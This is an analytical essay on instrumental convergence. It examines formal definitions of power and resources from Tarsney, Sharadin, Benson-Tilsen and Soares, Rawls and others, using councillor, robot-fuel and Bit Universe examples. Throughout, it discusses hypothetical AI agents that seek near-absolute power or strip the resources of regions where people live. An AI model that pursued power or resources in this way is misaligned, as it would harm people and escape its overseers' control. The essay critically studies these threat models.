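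The argument is weakest for resources. Tarsney says that money, energy or computing power can increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority, insofar as they help with whatever ends it sets itself, but he admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". For instance, a large donation might help the councillor get a library or a car park built, but the park's supporters might refuse to work with anyone who accepts it. Whether money increases her power depends on how the park's supporters actually behave, which no definition of power can settle.

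### The costs of a larger menu

Gallow doubts that having more options is always useful. A longer list of options takes more time to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and competition, which may damage an agent's relationships.

These costs don't make Tarsney's theorems false. If a diner dislikes spending ten minutes over a menu, then soup at once and soup in ten minutes are different outcomes for him. The long menu offers only soup in ten minutes, so its option set does not include everything on the short menu, and it does not give him more power in the sense of inclusion. No cost can be a counterexample, because an option that brings such a cost no longer counts as more powerful. Inclusion therefore rules out costs much as the words "without incurring costs" do in the definition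 that Gallow considers tautological. It is still an improvement on that definition, because one can check whether one set of lotteries includes another without knowing the agent's goals.

However, the definition may almost never apply. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which each outcome is described in enough detail about what the agent did that no outcome can follow from two different acts. He thinks agents in the real world face grand world decisions. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π, for instance, might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower anyone. In a grand world decision, two acts have no outcomes in common, so neither option set can include the other, and neither inclusion nor interiority can rank them. Permuted inclusion can, but it is only weakly convergent.

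Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank a real agent's options, because nearly every choice closes off something that another would have left open. He compares them to free information and infinitely repeated games, which are worth studying even though they never occur in pure form. This defence is reasonable when an agent cares little about how it reaches an outcome. For example, a councillor who wants a park and doesn't mind which committee she sits on can treat a park as the same outcome on either committee. But an observer who treats the outcomes as the same has assumed something about her goals, and Tarsney wanted to make predictions without such assumptions.

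### A veto or a campaign

The four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney considers one natural measure of power that ranks them all, which takes the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages these figures. But he proves that no complete ranking of this type can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it ranks one option above another.

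His proof works for three or more outcomes, and the councillor's plot illustrates it. In one seat, she can veto one use of the plot, and a draw then gives each of the other two a 1/2 chance. In another seat, she can campaign for one use, which gives it a 3/5 chance and leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

If she would be content with anything but a park, her utilities for the park, the library and the car park are (0, 1, 1). Vetoing the park guarantees her a utility of 1, while campaigning for the library or the car park gives her 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. If she would be content only with a park, her utilities are (1, 0, 0). Vetoing the library or the car park then gives her 1/2, and campaigning for the park gives her 3/5. A councillor therefore does better with the veto if she is easy to please and with the campaign if she is hard to please.

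Both types are compatible with complete ignorance about which use she favours. If nearly all councillors reject exactly one of the three uses, and each use is equally likely to be the rejected one, a random councillor will almost certainly take the veto. If nearly all want exactly one use, again with equal probability for each, she will almost certainly campaign. Both distributions are symmetric, and giving every other utility function a small share of the probability makes them regular. A complete ranking must put one seat at least as high as the other, and whichever it favours, one of these distributions makes the opposite choice more likely.

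With the veto, the councillor can give any single use a chance of 1/2 and any pair of uses a chance of 1. With the campaign, those chances are 3/5 and 4/5. The averaging measure takes the mean over all eight sets of outcomes, including the empty set and the full set, which gives the veto 0.6875 and the campaign 0.65. It therefore ranks the veto higher even when nearly every councillor would rather campaign.

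Tarsney concludes that a notion of power based purely on first principles or conceptual analysis must either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose. To do better, an observer needs to know something about how the agents came to have their goals. For instance, suppose the councillor's favourite use has a utility of 1, her least favourite 0 and the remaining one *x*. The veto is worth (1 + *x*)/2 to her and the campaign 3/5 + *x*/5, so she should take the veto if *x* is above 1/3. If her utilities are independent and uniformly distributed before this rescaling, *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and she takes the veto with probability 2/3. POWER can rank any two states because it includes such a distribution over goals.

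### Near-absolute power

The incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain almost total control. Absolute power in Tarsney's sense, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, gives an agent the highest possible expected utility, whatever its goals. It also ranks above every lesser option set under inclusion and, under interiority, above every option that does not let the agent make some set of outcomes certain.

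Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but falling slightly short of it makes little difference. Suppose that as mayor the councillor could give any use of the plot a 98 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. Being mayor does not strictly outrank the veto, because only the veto can rule out a use completely. But being mayor is worth 0.98 + 0.01*x* to her, so the veto is worth more only if *x* is above about 0.98. With uniform utilities, about 2 per cent of random councillors would keep the veto.

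That comparison assumes that she can become mayor without effort or risk. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it, or seeking it has serious drawbacks. Suppose an attempt would give her absolute power with probability *q* and her least favourite outcome otherwise. She should give up the veto only if *q* is greater than (1 + *x*)/2. No councillor would try with less than an even chance of success. With uniform utilities, half of them would try if the chance were 75 per cent, and four in five if it were 90 per cent.

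Tarsney thinks it would be especially interesting to do calculations like this one for AI agents, but that they require well-motivated assumptions about the agents' utilities and about how bad a failed attempt would be for them. If future AI agents live among many rivals, as people do now, and seeking power is risky and rules out things they want, he expects instrumental convergence to be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

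## Resources as whatever is useful for most goals

Tarsney's option sets are hard to apply to ordinary possessions, so anyone who wants to predict what an agent will try to get still needs an account of money, energy and computing power. People usually call such things resources, and they often explain the word by what resources do:

*Something is a resource if having more of it would help agents achieve most final goals in most situations.*

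This is a functional definition, like the definition of "poison" as a harmful substance. It is easy to confuse three claims that use it:

1. Resources are useful for most final goals.
2. There are resources.
3. Energy is a resource.

The claim that resources are useful restates the definition, but the other two claims could be false. Suppose everyone in a castle wants to get through a different door, each door has its own key, and nobody can copy, trade or melt down a key. Every key is useful to someone, but no key is a resource. A skeleton key would be a resource, but a visitor couldn't tell which key it was without knowing something about the locks.

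The weak thesis is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, so it requires at least that resources exist. Predicting that AI agents will want electricity or computer chips also requires specific claims about electricity and chips, with separate evidence for each.

Some writers use "resource" more loosely for anything that matters to a particular agent's success, as Carlsmith does with the blocks and ramps in the game of hide and seek. Resources in this sense exist whenever any agent has a use for something, but other agents won't necessarily want them.

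### The magic button

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin imagines a magic button whose only effect is to immediately achieve one of the goals of whoever presses it. If such a button existed, every agent would have an instrumental reason to press it and to keep pressing it.

The button is a convergent means by definition, because its effect is defined in terms of the presser's goals. We can see that it would be useful without knowing how it works or what anyone wants. But the definition gives no reason to think that such a button exists, and an inventor couldn't build one from it.

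Even this button would not always be worth pressing. Suppose a man wants a drink and also wants to stay sober. He has a reason to press the button, because it might give him the drink, but his wish to stay sober may be a stronger reason to leave it alone. Sharadin asks only whether agents would have instrumental reasons to do dangerous things, not how strong those reasons would be, though he suspects they would usually be extremely weak.

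### What it takes to promote a goal

Ordinary things don't guarantee that a goal is achieved, so it matters what "help" means. Sharadin considers Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligent agent would have an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources, almost whatever its goals. He accepts the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. Bostrom's conclusion depends on whether acquiring that much promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin thinks the stakes are too high to settle this by intuition.

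On the probabilistic account, an action φ promotes a goal *G* if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline *B*:

pr(G | the agent does φ) > B

Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind, since he writes about increasing an agent's chances of success. But it is surprisingly hard to choose the baseline. Sharadin shows this with an academic called Artie:

- The baseline could be the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
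- It could be the chance of success if the agent does not do φ. Suppose writing to either the chair of the department or the dean would get Artie the job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then fails to promote his goal, although it guarantees success.
- It could be the chance of success just before the action. Artie has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically and almost none if he never publishes. He is so likely to publish regularly that his overall chance is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent, so it would count as working against his goal, even though it is far better than not publishing.

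The solution that Sharadin favours, which he developed with Dellsén, is to compare each action with a particular alternative ψ:

pr(G | the agent does φ) > pr(G | the agent does ψ)

Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal, while publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

This change makes Bostrom's claim incomplete until someone names the alternative. Acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none plausibly promotes almost any goal. Sharadin doesn't find this frightening, because agents will rarely have only those two options. By the same reasoning, cooking and eating people rather than poison will promote almost any goal a man called Brett has, but that is no reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. One could even give every AI agent a basic income, so that none ever has to choose between extreme resources and none.

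Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that acquiring extreme rather than moderate levels of resources promotes almost any goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with a fortune.

The functional definition has the same ambiguity. "Money is a resource" could mean that having some money is better than having none for most goals, or that having more is always better than having less. The first claim is much easier to believe, but it gives an agent no reason to keep accumulating money.

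### Fit between a goal and the world

The other account of promotion that Sharadin considers is based on fit. An action promotes a goal if the world in which the agent does it fits the goal better than the world did before. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, for example, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of the grains fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half.

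One attraction of this account is that it allows an agent to promote an impossible goal. For example, the goal of achieving nothing is impossible, because success would itself be an achievement. But someone with this goal could still get closer to it by frustrating her other goals.

Sharadin argues that, on this account, extreme levels of resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves them. If he already has a million dollars, a world in which he has one more dollar fits his goal of buying gum no better.

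This argument seems weaker than the one about probability. If the world in which Sia buys a counting machine includes everything that happens afterwards, that world may well fit her goal better, because she will count more sand in it. If a world includes only the immediate result of an act, walking to the shop doesn't promote the goal of buying gum, since the walker doesn't have any gum yet. Hardly any preparation would then promote a goal, so there would be almost no resources in the functional sense. That would follow from a very narrow meaning of "useful", and we would learn nothing from it about energy or money.

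Sharadin grants that defenders of fit usually combine it with probability, and says his argument about alternatives then applies again. A natural way to combine them is expected utility, which accounts for both degrees of success and the chance of failure. On this approach, φ rather than ψ promotes an agent's goals if φ has the higher expected utility.

Even the gum buyer might then gain slightly from a fortune. Suppose a moderate amount of money gives him a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the gum and a fortune gives him 99.99 per cent, because it protects him against a lost wallet or a sudden price rise. If a failed attempt to get rich would leave him without gum, he should make the attempt only if its chance of failing is below about 0.09 per cent. So extra resources can be useful for a modest goal without being worth pursuing.

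The result is different for an open-ended goal such as calculating the decimals of π. Suppose an agent can calculate a trillion digits with moderate resources and a thousand trillion with extreme ones. If its utility is proportional to the number of digits, and trying and failing to get the extreme resources would leave it with no digits, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

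Sharadin makes two points about such goals. First, Bostrom would have to show that they are common among superintelligent agents, and has not done so. Second, resources worth having may not be worth pursuing, which is much like Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire. For example, a failed attempt to get extreme resources could be devastating.

A large enough gain can justify the risk of failure, so that risk doesn't show that the agent calculating π would hold back. The more important questions are how many agents have open-ended goals and how quickly the value of further success declines for them. We can't answer either from the definition of "resource".

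### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to argue that agents will tend to seize resources. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final states of the regions.

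The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and unallocated resources stay in the pool. Resources can include a technology that makes further actions possible, or whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region, so they need not be physical.

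The model allows for useless resources, since there could be one that no worthwhile action needs. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that resources are "never detrimental", and their assumptions guarantee this. The agent can ignore any resource without penalty, its utility doesn't depend on what it owns, and no region changes in response to the size of its pool. An agent with more resources can therefore carry out any plan it could have carried out with fewer. The model can't represent a case like the one in Hobbes, where a rich man's wealth attracts envy, unless the man does something with his money.

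An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to all of the region's states. It has a "cheap lunch" there if it can take a series of actions that return all the resources they use and also produce something new. The main theorem says that every optimal strategy takes new resources from a region if the agent is indifferent to it and has a cheap lunch there that meets three conditions:

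- The cheap lunch uses only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves free.
- It supplies the extra resources which that plan needs.
- The plan achieves more in the other regions than the agent could achieve there without those extra resources.

For example, suppose an agent cares about a garden and is indifferent to a nearby wood. Its best plan for the garden is worth 6 if it takes nothing from the wood, but it can achieve 8 if it takes firewood to heat the greenhouse. Any optimal plan therefore takes something from the wood.

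Another theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the wood. If the state of the wood can change the agent's utility by at most 1, the agent will still take something from the wood, because 8 is more than 6 + 1. If the state of the wood can change its utility by as much as 3, the theorem no longer applies and the agent might leave the wood alone.

### What the theorem adds

The theorem's last condition already requires the new resources to be useful, so the theorem can't show that firewood, energy or anything else is a resource in the functional sense. It shows that an optimal agent will take something useful when doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about, or too little to outweigh the gain. This inference from usefulness to pursuit works because the other assumptions exclude most of the drawbacks that separate the weak thesis from the strong one.

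Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and "will seem trivial" to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They aim to make the assumptions explicit. The theorem also corrects the mistaken expectation that an AI indifferent to people would leave them alone. Such an AI has no reason of its own to spare the region where people live, so it will strip that region if it can use what it finds there.

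"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" applies its theorem to Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would not bother with humanity. It replies that abundant energy elsewhere isn't enough, because an agent could take that energy and the Earth's as well. This is a good reply if the agent always has a use for more. But if other regions already supply everything the agent can use, the Earth's energy would not improve its plan, and the theorem's last condition fails. An agent that only wants gum could therefore leave humanity alone even in a universe with fairly few resources.

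Benson-Tilsen and Soares also say that most agents will have a strong incentive to gain resources, but their theorems don't use a distribution over goals or a count of them. One result assumes only that the agent doesn't care what happens in a particular region. If the agent can get new resources there without using any it already has, at least one optimal strategy takes them. But if the agent has no use for them, a strategy that leaves them alone is just as good.

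The paper's definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to return all the resources it uses. This is stricter than its example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and only generate that much energy later. A panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to make it would qualify only if a single step of the model lasted at least a year.

One example of the model is a "Bit Universe", whose regions contain bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

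Suppose the agent starts with no energy and cares about a region with three 0s. It can burn one of them and use the energy to turn another into a 1, but burning the third leaves nothing to switch, so it ends up with a single 1. If there is another region of three bits that it does not care about, it can burn all of those and use the energy to turn all three 0s into 1s.

In this example, energy is what an agent gets by burning bits. Its usefulness follows from the rules of the universe and the agent's wish for 1s, not from its definition. An agent that wanted every bit to stay as it was would have no use for energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will not leave a region alone, whatever its values, but they have shown this only for agents that want 1s and differ in how much weight they give to each region.

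### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or what they wanted from life. To give them a basis for choosing, he supposes that they want "primary goods", which he defines as things that any rational person can be assumed to want. He says these goods are usually useful for any rational plan of life.

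Rawls then lists the chief primary goods that a society distributes: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He later adds a sense of one's own worth. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, which society influences less directly. Rawls says it seems evident that the social goods fit his description. This claim is separate from his functional definition of primary goods, so he could be wrong that income fits the definition even though he is free to define the term as he likes.

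Rawls also assumes that people prefer more of these goods to less. Kis points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that this preference is the only relevant thing the people choosing the principles know about themselves, and that it implies the goods are neutral. If the goods suit some plans of life better than others, the choice of principles is biased from the start.

Adina Schwartz made an objection of this kind in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). She argued that the assumption would help to produce a society based on wanting more wealth rather than less, which would be unacceptable to someone who discovered that she was a socialist. Giving away her extra money wouldn't solve the socialist's problem, because she objects to the society she would have to live in. Thomas Nagel argued similarly that primary goods favour individualistic plans over those that depend on people's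 relationships with one another.

A person might also want only a limited amount of a primary good. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* compares such goods to boots for climbing a mountain. If a plan of life could only succeed or fail, as a climb does, nobody would want more than enough, just as nobody needs two pairs of boots for one mountain. Sharadin makes the same point about gum. But *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues that rational people are unlikely to see their lives this way, because they would have to treat a plan of life much as saints treat salvation. Most plans can go better or worse, so extra income may help even after a person has enough to get by.

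In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls describes his original account of primary goods as a serious weakness. It left unclear whether the list depended only on natural facts about human psychology or also on a moral conception of the person. In the revised account, it depends on both. People have two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods are what they need as free and equal citizens, rather than what they happen to want.

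People who don't want more wealth are evidence against the psychological version of the claim, but they don't refute the revised one, because people may not want what they need as citizens. This suits Rawls, who wants a public standard for comparing people's shares, not a forecast of their behaviour. A defender of instrumental convergence can't make the same change without giving up the predictions. If "resources" meant what an AI agent needs to be a good citizen, it might be well worth giving the agent resources, but nobody could infer that it would try to get them.

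## Resources identified without reference to their usefulness

Rawls both defined primary goods and listed them, and only the list could be wrong. People who want to predict what AI agents will acquire can likewise name particular things instead of relying on the functional definition of "resource". They might say that more electricity would help agents achieve most final goals. Whether that is true depends on what electricity can do and what agents want.

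A claim like this has empirical content, and bears on the risk from AI, if the thing it names meets four conditions:

1. An observer can recognise it before knowing what anyone will use it for. A surveyor can find coal in a hillside without asking about the owner's plans.
2. An observer can compare amounts of it. Otherwise it is unclear what getting more of it would mean.
3. The claim that it is useful could turn out to be false.
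4. People need it too, or it gives an agent control over something they need. If AI agents only ever competed for dust on the far side of the Moon, hardly anyone would have to worry.

A claim about a thing can be true by definition even if we can recognise the thing in advance. Anyone can recognise a gold coin, but "gold coins help with every goal that gold coins can serve" cannot be false. The condition about people's needs matters only for the argument about risk, since a claim about lunar dust, which people don't need, could still be informative.

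### Space, time, matter and free energy

Omohundro calls space, time, matter and free energy basic resources, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals. Physicists measure these in cubic metres, seconds, kilograms and joules, without reference to anyone's goals.

Free energy is energy that can do work. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship at the same temperature as the sea can't run its engine on that heat. Work here has its physical meaning, force multiplied by distance, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the energy is useful to anyone. Lifting a 10-kilogram stone by one metre takes about 98 joules, whatever the stone will be used for.

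Comparing amounts without reference to usefulness is harder. Two tonnes of iron are more than one, but a tonne of iron and a tonne of water are hardly the same amount of a resource. Adding cubic metres, kilograms and joules into a single total requires deciding how much each one matters, which depends on what people will do with them. The political scientist Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote that a resource is one "solely because of the uses to which it can be put". Knight thought it even more evident that the amount of a resource depends on its uses. He seems right about totals that combine different things, but an engineer can compare the energy in two heaps of coal without knowing who will burn them.

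Baldwin adds that neither oil nor uranium was a power resource before the nineteenth century, because no one had any use for them. But a barrel of oil contained as much chemical energy in 1700 as it does today. People have since learned to release that energy and built machines that run on it. One could therefore restrict the claim to energy that an agent can release with the technology it has. An observer would then need to know the agent's abilities, but still not its goals.

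Bostrom's claim that basic physical resources could serve almost any goal likewise assumes mature technology. He has particular technologies in mind, such as self-replicating space probes and molecular manufacturing, and these might prove impossible or less versatile than he expects, so the claim could be false. It would be nearly true by definition if "mature technology" meant technology that can turn any material into whatever an agent wants.

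The four physical quantities differ most in how they relate to people's needs. An AI that runs for an extra year doesn't take a year away from anyone, and few people would miss a cubic kilometre of empty space. But people depend on free energy on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that plants and other biomass hold about 10⁸ joules per square metre, or about ten days of sunlight. People's food comes from the same sunlight, so an AI that covered farmland with solar panels would deprive them of something they need, whereas one that collected sunlight in the asteroid belt would not.

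### Why nearly every activity takes some energy

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI, describes someone who finds a huge alien structure with pipes and a superconducting cable. Because so many operations require energy, she can guess that intelligent beings built it for a purpose, even if she can't tell whether they wanted to make cars or computers. This meets the condition about recognition, since she can identify a superconductor by its electrical resistance without knowing what the aliens wanted.

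For computing, physics sets a minimum. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. Suppose a memory cell contains either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, falls by *k* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Releasing an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. The computer must therefore release at least

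Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The limit doesn't apply to every step of a calculation, because a computer can in principle run some steps reversibly and erase nothing. But an agent with a finite memory that keeps recording new observations will eventually have to erase something. It will also need energy to move things against friction and to repair itself. So an agent needs some free energy for almost any goal that requires continued activity. This isn't true by definition, because it depends on the second law, which physicists could only establish by studying how heat and engines behave.

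However, the amount of energy an agent needs could be tiny. At Landauer's limit, erasing a trillion bits takes 2.9 billionths of a joule, and a day's sunlight on one square metre of land could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁷ bits. Real computers use far more energy than that, but even an agent that needs a power station may have no use for a second one, just as people need salt to live but hardly anyone wants another kilogram of it.

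In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) claims that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. Landauer's limit supports only the first claim.

### Ten sites in a line

A small example shows how far apart those claims can be. Suppose ten sites lie in a line, one step apart, and a robot starts one step before site 1. Its only goal is to reach one of the sites, and each step uses one unit of fuel. There are ten possible goals, one for each site, and extra fuel helps with a goal if the robot could not otherwise reach that site:

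- Having ten units instead of none helps with all ten goals.
- Having ten units instead of three helps with seven.
- Having four units instead of three helps with one, the goal of reaching site 4.
- Having eleven units instead of ten helps with none.

The total usefulness of a supply of fuel is the difference it makes to have all of it instead of none. Its marginal usefulness is the difference made by one more unit. If *p*₁ is the probability that the robot's goal is site 1, *p*₂ the probability that it is site 2, and so on, then for a robot with *f* units of fuel

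total usefulness = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_f

marginal usefulness of another unit = p_(f+1)

Every goal requires fuel. If all ten goals are equally likely, ten units have a total usefulness of 1, but each unit has a marginal usefulness of only 1/10 because it brings just one more goal within reach. If every goal lies within three steps, a fourth unit helps with none of them, even though the robot still can't reach any goal without fuel.

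The claim "More fuel is useful for most goals" is incomplete without the amount of fuel the agent already has and the amount it would gain. An AI agent that is already running has some energy and hardware, so predictions about it usually require a claim about how useful more of each would be.

Spare fuel may not help a robot, though it does no harm if the robot can leave it behind without losing anything else. A robot that has three units of fuel and wants to reach site 2 gains nothing from a fourth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke responses that make the resources less valuable.

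Uncertainty can make extra fuel useful to more agents. If the robot has to refuel before it learns which site it must reach, each of the first ten units raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points, so every robot in this position has a reason to take all ten.

The journey may also be uncertain. Suppose the robot knows that it must reach site 3, but at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a headwind and using two units instead of one. Three units are enough only if it meets no headwind, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. With four units it can also get through one headwind, and its chance of success rises to 97.2 per cent. A fifth unit raises it to 99.9 per cent and a sixth to 100 per cent, so a seventh is useless. If fetching each extra unit carried a 1 per cent risk of an accident that ended the mission, the robot should fetch a fourth and a fifth, but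 not a sixth.

Bostrom relies partly on this kind of reserve when he argues that a superintelligence would keep expanding even if it cared only about its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet and to calculate better ways of using what is there. The robot needs no more than six units of fuel because a headwind can make it use at most one extra unit per step. Whether a real agent ever reaches a point where it needs no more resources depends on what could go wrong and how much the next precaution would require.

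An open-ended goal, such as calculating the decimals of π, gives an agent a more direct reason to want more resources. But even an agent with such a goal may refuse more of a resource it needs. Omohundro argues that a rational system will divide its resources so that every part of the system would add the same expected utility if given slightly more. If its processors stand idle for lack of electricity, it has no use for more processors until it has more electricity.

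### Money

Money can substitute for many other resources. An agent that doesn't know whether it will need fuel or spare parts can keep dollars and buy either one later. Economists call goods fungible if people can freely replace one with another of the same kind. Guzzini (2010) gives banknotes as a prime example in *Power analysis*.

Whether money meets the conditions depends on what the word means. Turner remarks that green scraps of paper wouldn't help much if you were living alone near Alpha Centauri. If "money" means whatever sellers will accept for almost anything, then a lone traveller there has no money, and the remark is not a counterexample. But it is then true by definition that money can buy almost anything. If "money" means US dollars, the traveller can recognise and count the notes in her luggage even though they are useless to her. The claim that dollars help with most goals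 is then informative, because it depends on whether there are sellers nearby, what they sell and whether they accept dollars.

Amounts of money are easy to compare when prices are stable. A thousand dollars buys more of anything with a fixed price than a hundred dollars does. Comparing dollars from different decades requires an average of many prices, and that average depends on which goods it includes.

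Baldwin thinks that, tax problems aside, more money is almost always better than less for purchasing power, because a person can use the same money to pay druggists, farmers and insurance companies. But more purchasing power may not help someone achieve their goals. A man who wants only one stick of gum gains purchasing power from a second dollar but may have nothing to spend it on. The chess robot in Omohundro's essay, which tries to win as many games as possible, could spend extra money on chess books and tutors.

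Money is also useful only to agents that have to trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only if it can't gain more by force or other means. They think it reasonable to expect a machine to trade with people if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Dollars may therefore be most attractive to an AI that is too weak to take what it needs, such as electricity, without paying.

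People need money wherever they buy food and rent homes, but an AI that gets more money doesn't necessarily leave them with less of what they need. If it sells a translation for 50 dollars, the buyer presumably wanted the translation more than the money. People could still lose out later if the AI used its earnings to outbid them for land or electricity.

### Computing power

Engineers measure computing power by how many operations a machine performs per second and how much data it can store. They can do this without knowing what the machine is for, but which of two different machines is more powerful may depend on the task. A graphics chip, for example, does many similar calculations at once, so it may be much faster than an ordinary processor on one program and slower on another. Two identical machines still offer more computing power than one.

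An AI agent that runs on a computer needs some computing power to pursue any goal. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could use more of it to think faster, to run for longer, or to create simulated lives and civilisations. Thinking faster helps most with tasks that consist mainly of thinking. If a delivery takes one hour of planning and nine hours of driving, doubling the planner's speed saves half an hour, and doubling it again saves another quarter of an hour. More computing power can't save more than an hour in total unless the planner also uses it to find a shorter route.

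The claim about computing power could also be false for a theoretical reason. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume in their model that an agent takes the best strategy without having to search for it. They suggest that the incentive to acquire computing power may apply only to bounded agents, which can't work out everything that follows from what they know. An agent that already acted perfectly would not need a faster processor to make decisions, though it might want one for another purpose, such as creating simulated lives. Actual AI systems are bounded, so this exception probably matters more for the theory than for predictions about them.

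People don't need computing power the way they need food, but hospitals and banks depend on it, and data centres use electricity and land. The risk to people depends on which computers an AI acquires. Renting idle machines would hardly affect anyone, but taking over a hospital's computers could kill patients.

### Power resources in world politics

Some things an AI might want are useful mainly because they influence people. Scholars of international politics have tried to list such things for states, and Baldwin argued in 1979 that the lists were misleading. He uses "power" for any case in which one actor gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. Almost everyone thinks of power resources as the means of doing this, but he finds it difficult to imagine what would not count as one. For example, a smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, while getting a raise may take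 a threat to resign.

Baldwin concludes that nobody can identify a power resource without specifying who might try to get whom to do what. He doesn't think this requirement makes predictions less accurate, since it is easier to judge whether an architect has enough material once one knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral.

A resource in one situation can be a handicap in another. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but they hinder a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. In Guzzini's example, someone who points a gun at a man who wants to die has no power over him, because the threat works only on people who want to live.

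Baldwin expects some power resources, such as money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises, to work in many situations, and others, such as hula hoops, to work in few. But he thinks none of them is nearly as fungible in politics as money is in a market. He recommends assuming that a power resource works only in particular situations until there is evidence that it works more widely. That seems a sensible starting point for AI as well, since embarrassing secrets about one official may give an AI a great deal of influence over her but none over her successor.

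If analysts ignore these differences, they can easily argue in a circle. According to Guzzini, some scholars explained the American defeat in Vietnam by saying that the United States had enough power but lacked the will to use it. He objects that this explanation fits any outcome. If the stronger side wins, its resources explain the victory, and if it loses, its failure to use them explains the defeat. Baldwin mocks this reasoning by imagining an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats lost the Third World War, and who blames its leaders' lack of skill. Baldwin would rather say that such a country has the wrong resources for the contest, like someone who holds a great bridge hand but is playing poker.

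His own approach can also become circular. Guzzini points out that if only things that would influence the other side count as power resources, then power resources never fail. An analyst who waited until after the war could cross off whatever had not worked. To avoid this, she has to describe the situation and list the resources before she knows who won. But Guzzini thinks a list for one narrowly defined situation allows few predictions about others, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to provide predictions about many situations.

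Putting numbers on power does not solve the problem. Baldwin describes a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior official at the Central Intelligence Agency:

perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

*C* stands for population and territory, *E* for economic capability, *M* for military capability, *S* for strategic purpose and *W* for the will to pursue a national strategy. Cline scored the United States at 35 and the Soviet Union at 67.5. He could look up each country's population, but he had to judge strategic purpose himself, and he gave the United States 0.3 and the Soviet Union 0.8. Baldwin objects that the formula largely ignores what each state is trying to get others to do. Guzzini adds that power resources have no common measure of value, so any exchange rate between, say, tanks and population is a convention that others may reject. Money also depends on convention, but shops post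 prices in dollars and customers pay them every day.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Recognisable before its uses are known? | Amounts comparable? | Could the claim that more is useful be false? | Do people need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Yes | By volume, but location matters | Yes | Land, yes; outer space, hardly |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one agent's time is not taken from another's |
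| Matter | Yes | Within one material | Yes | Some materials |
| Free energy | Yes | Yes, in joules | Yes | Yes, for food and heat |
| US dollars | Yes | Yes, at given prices | Yes | Yes, where people buy what they need |
| Computing power | Yes | Roughly, for similar tasks | Yes | Mostly indirectly |
| Means of political influence | Only once the situation is specified | Rarely | Not if analysts list them after the outcome | Often |

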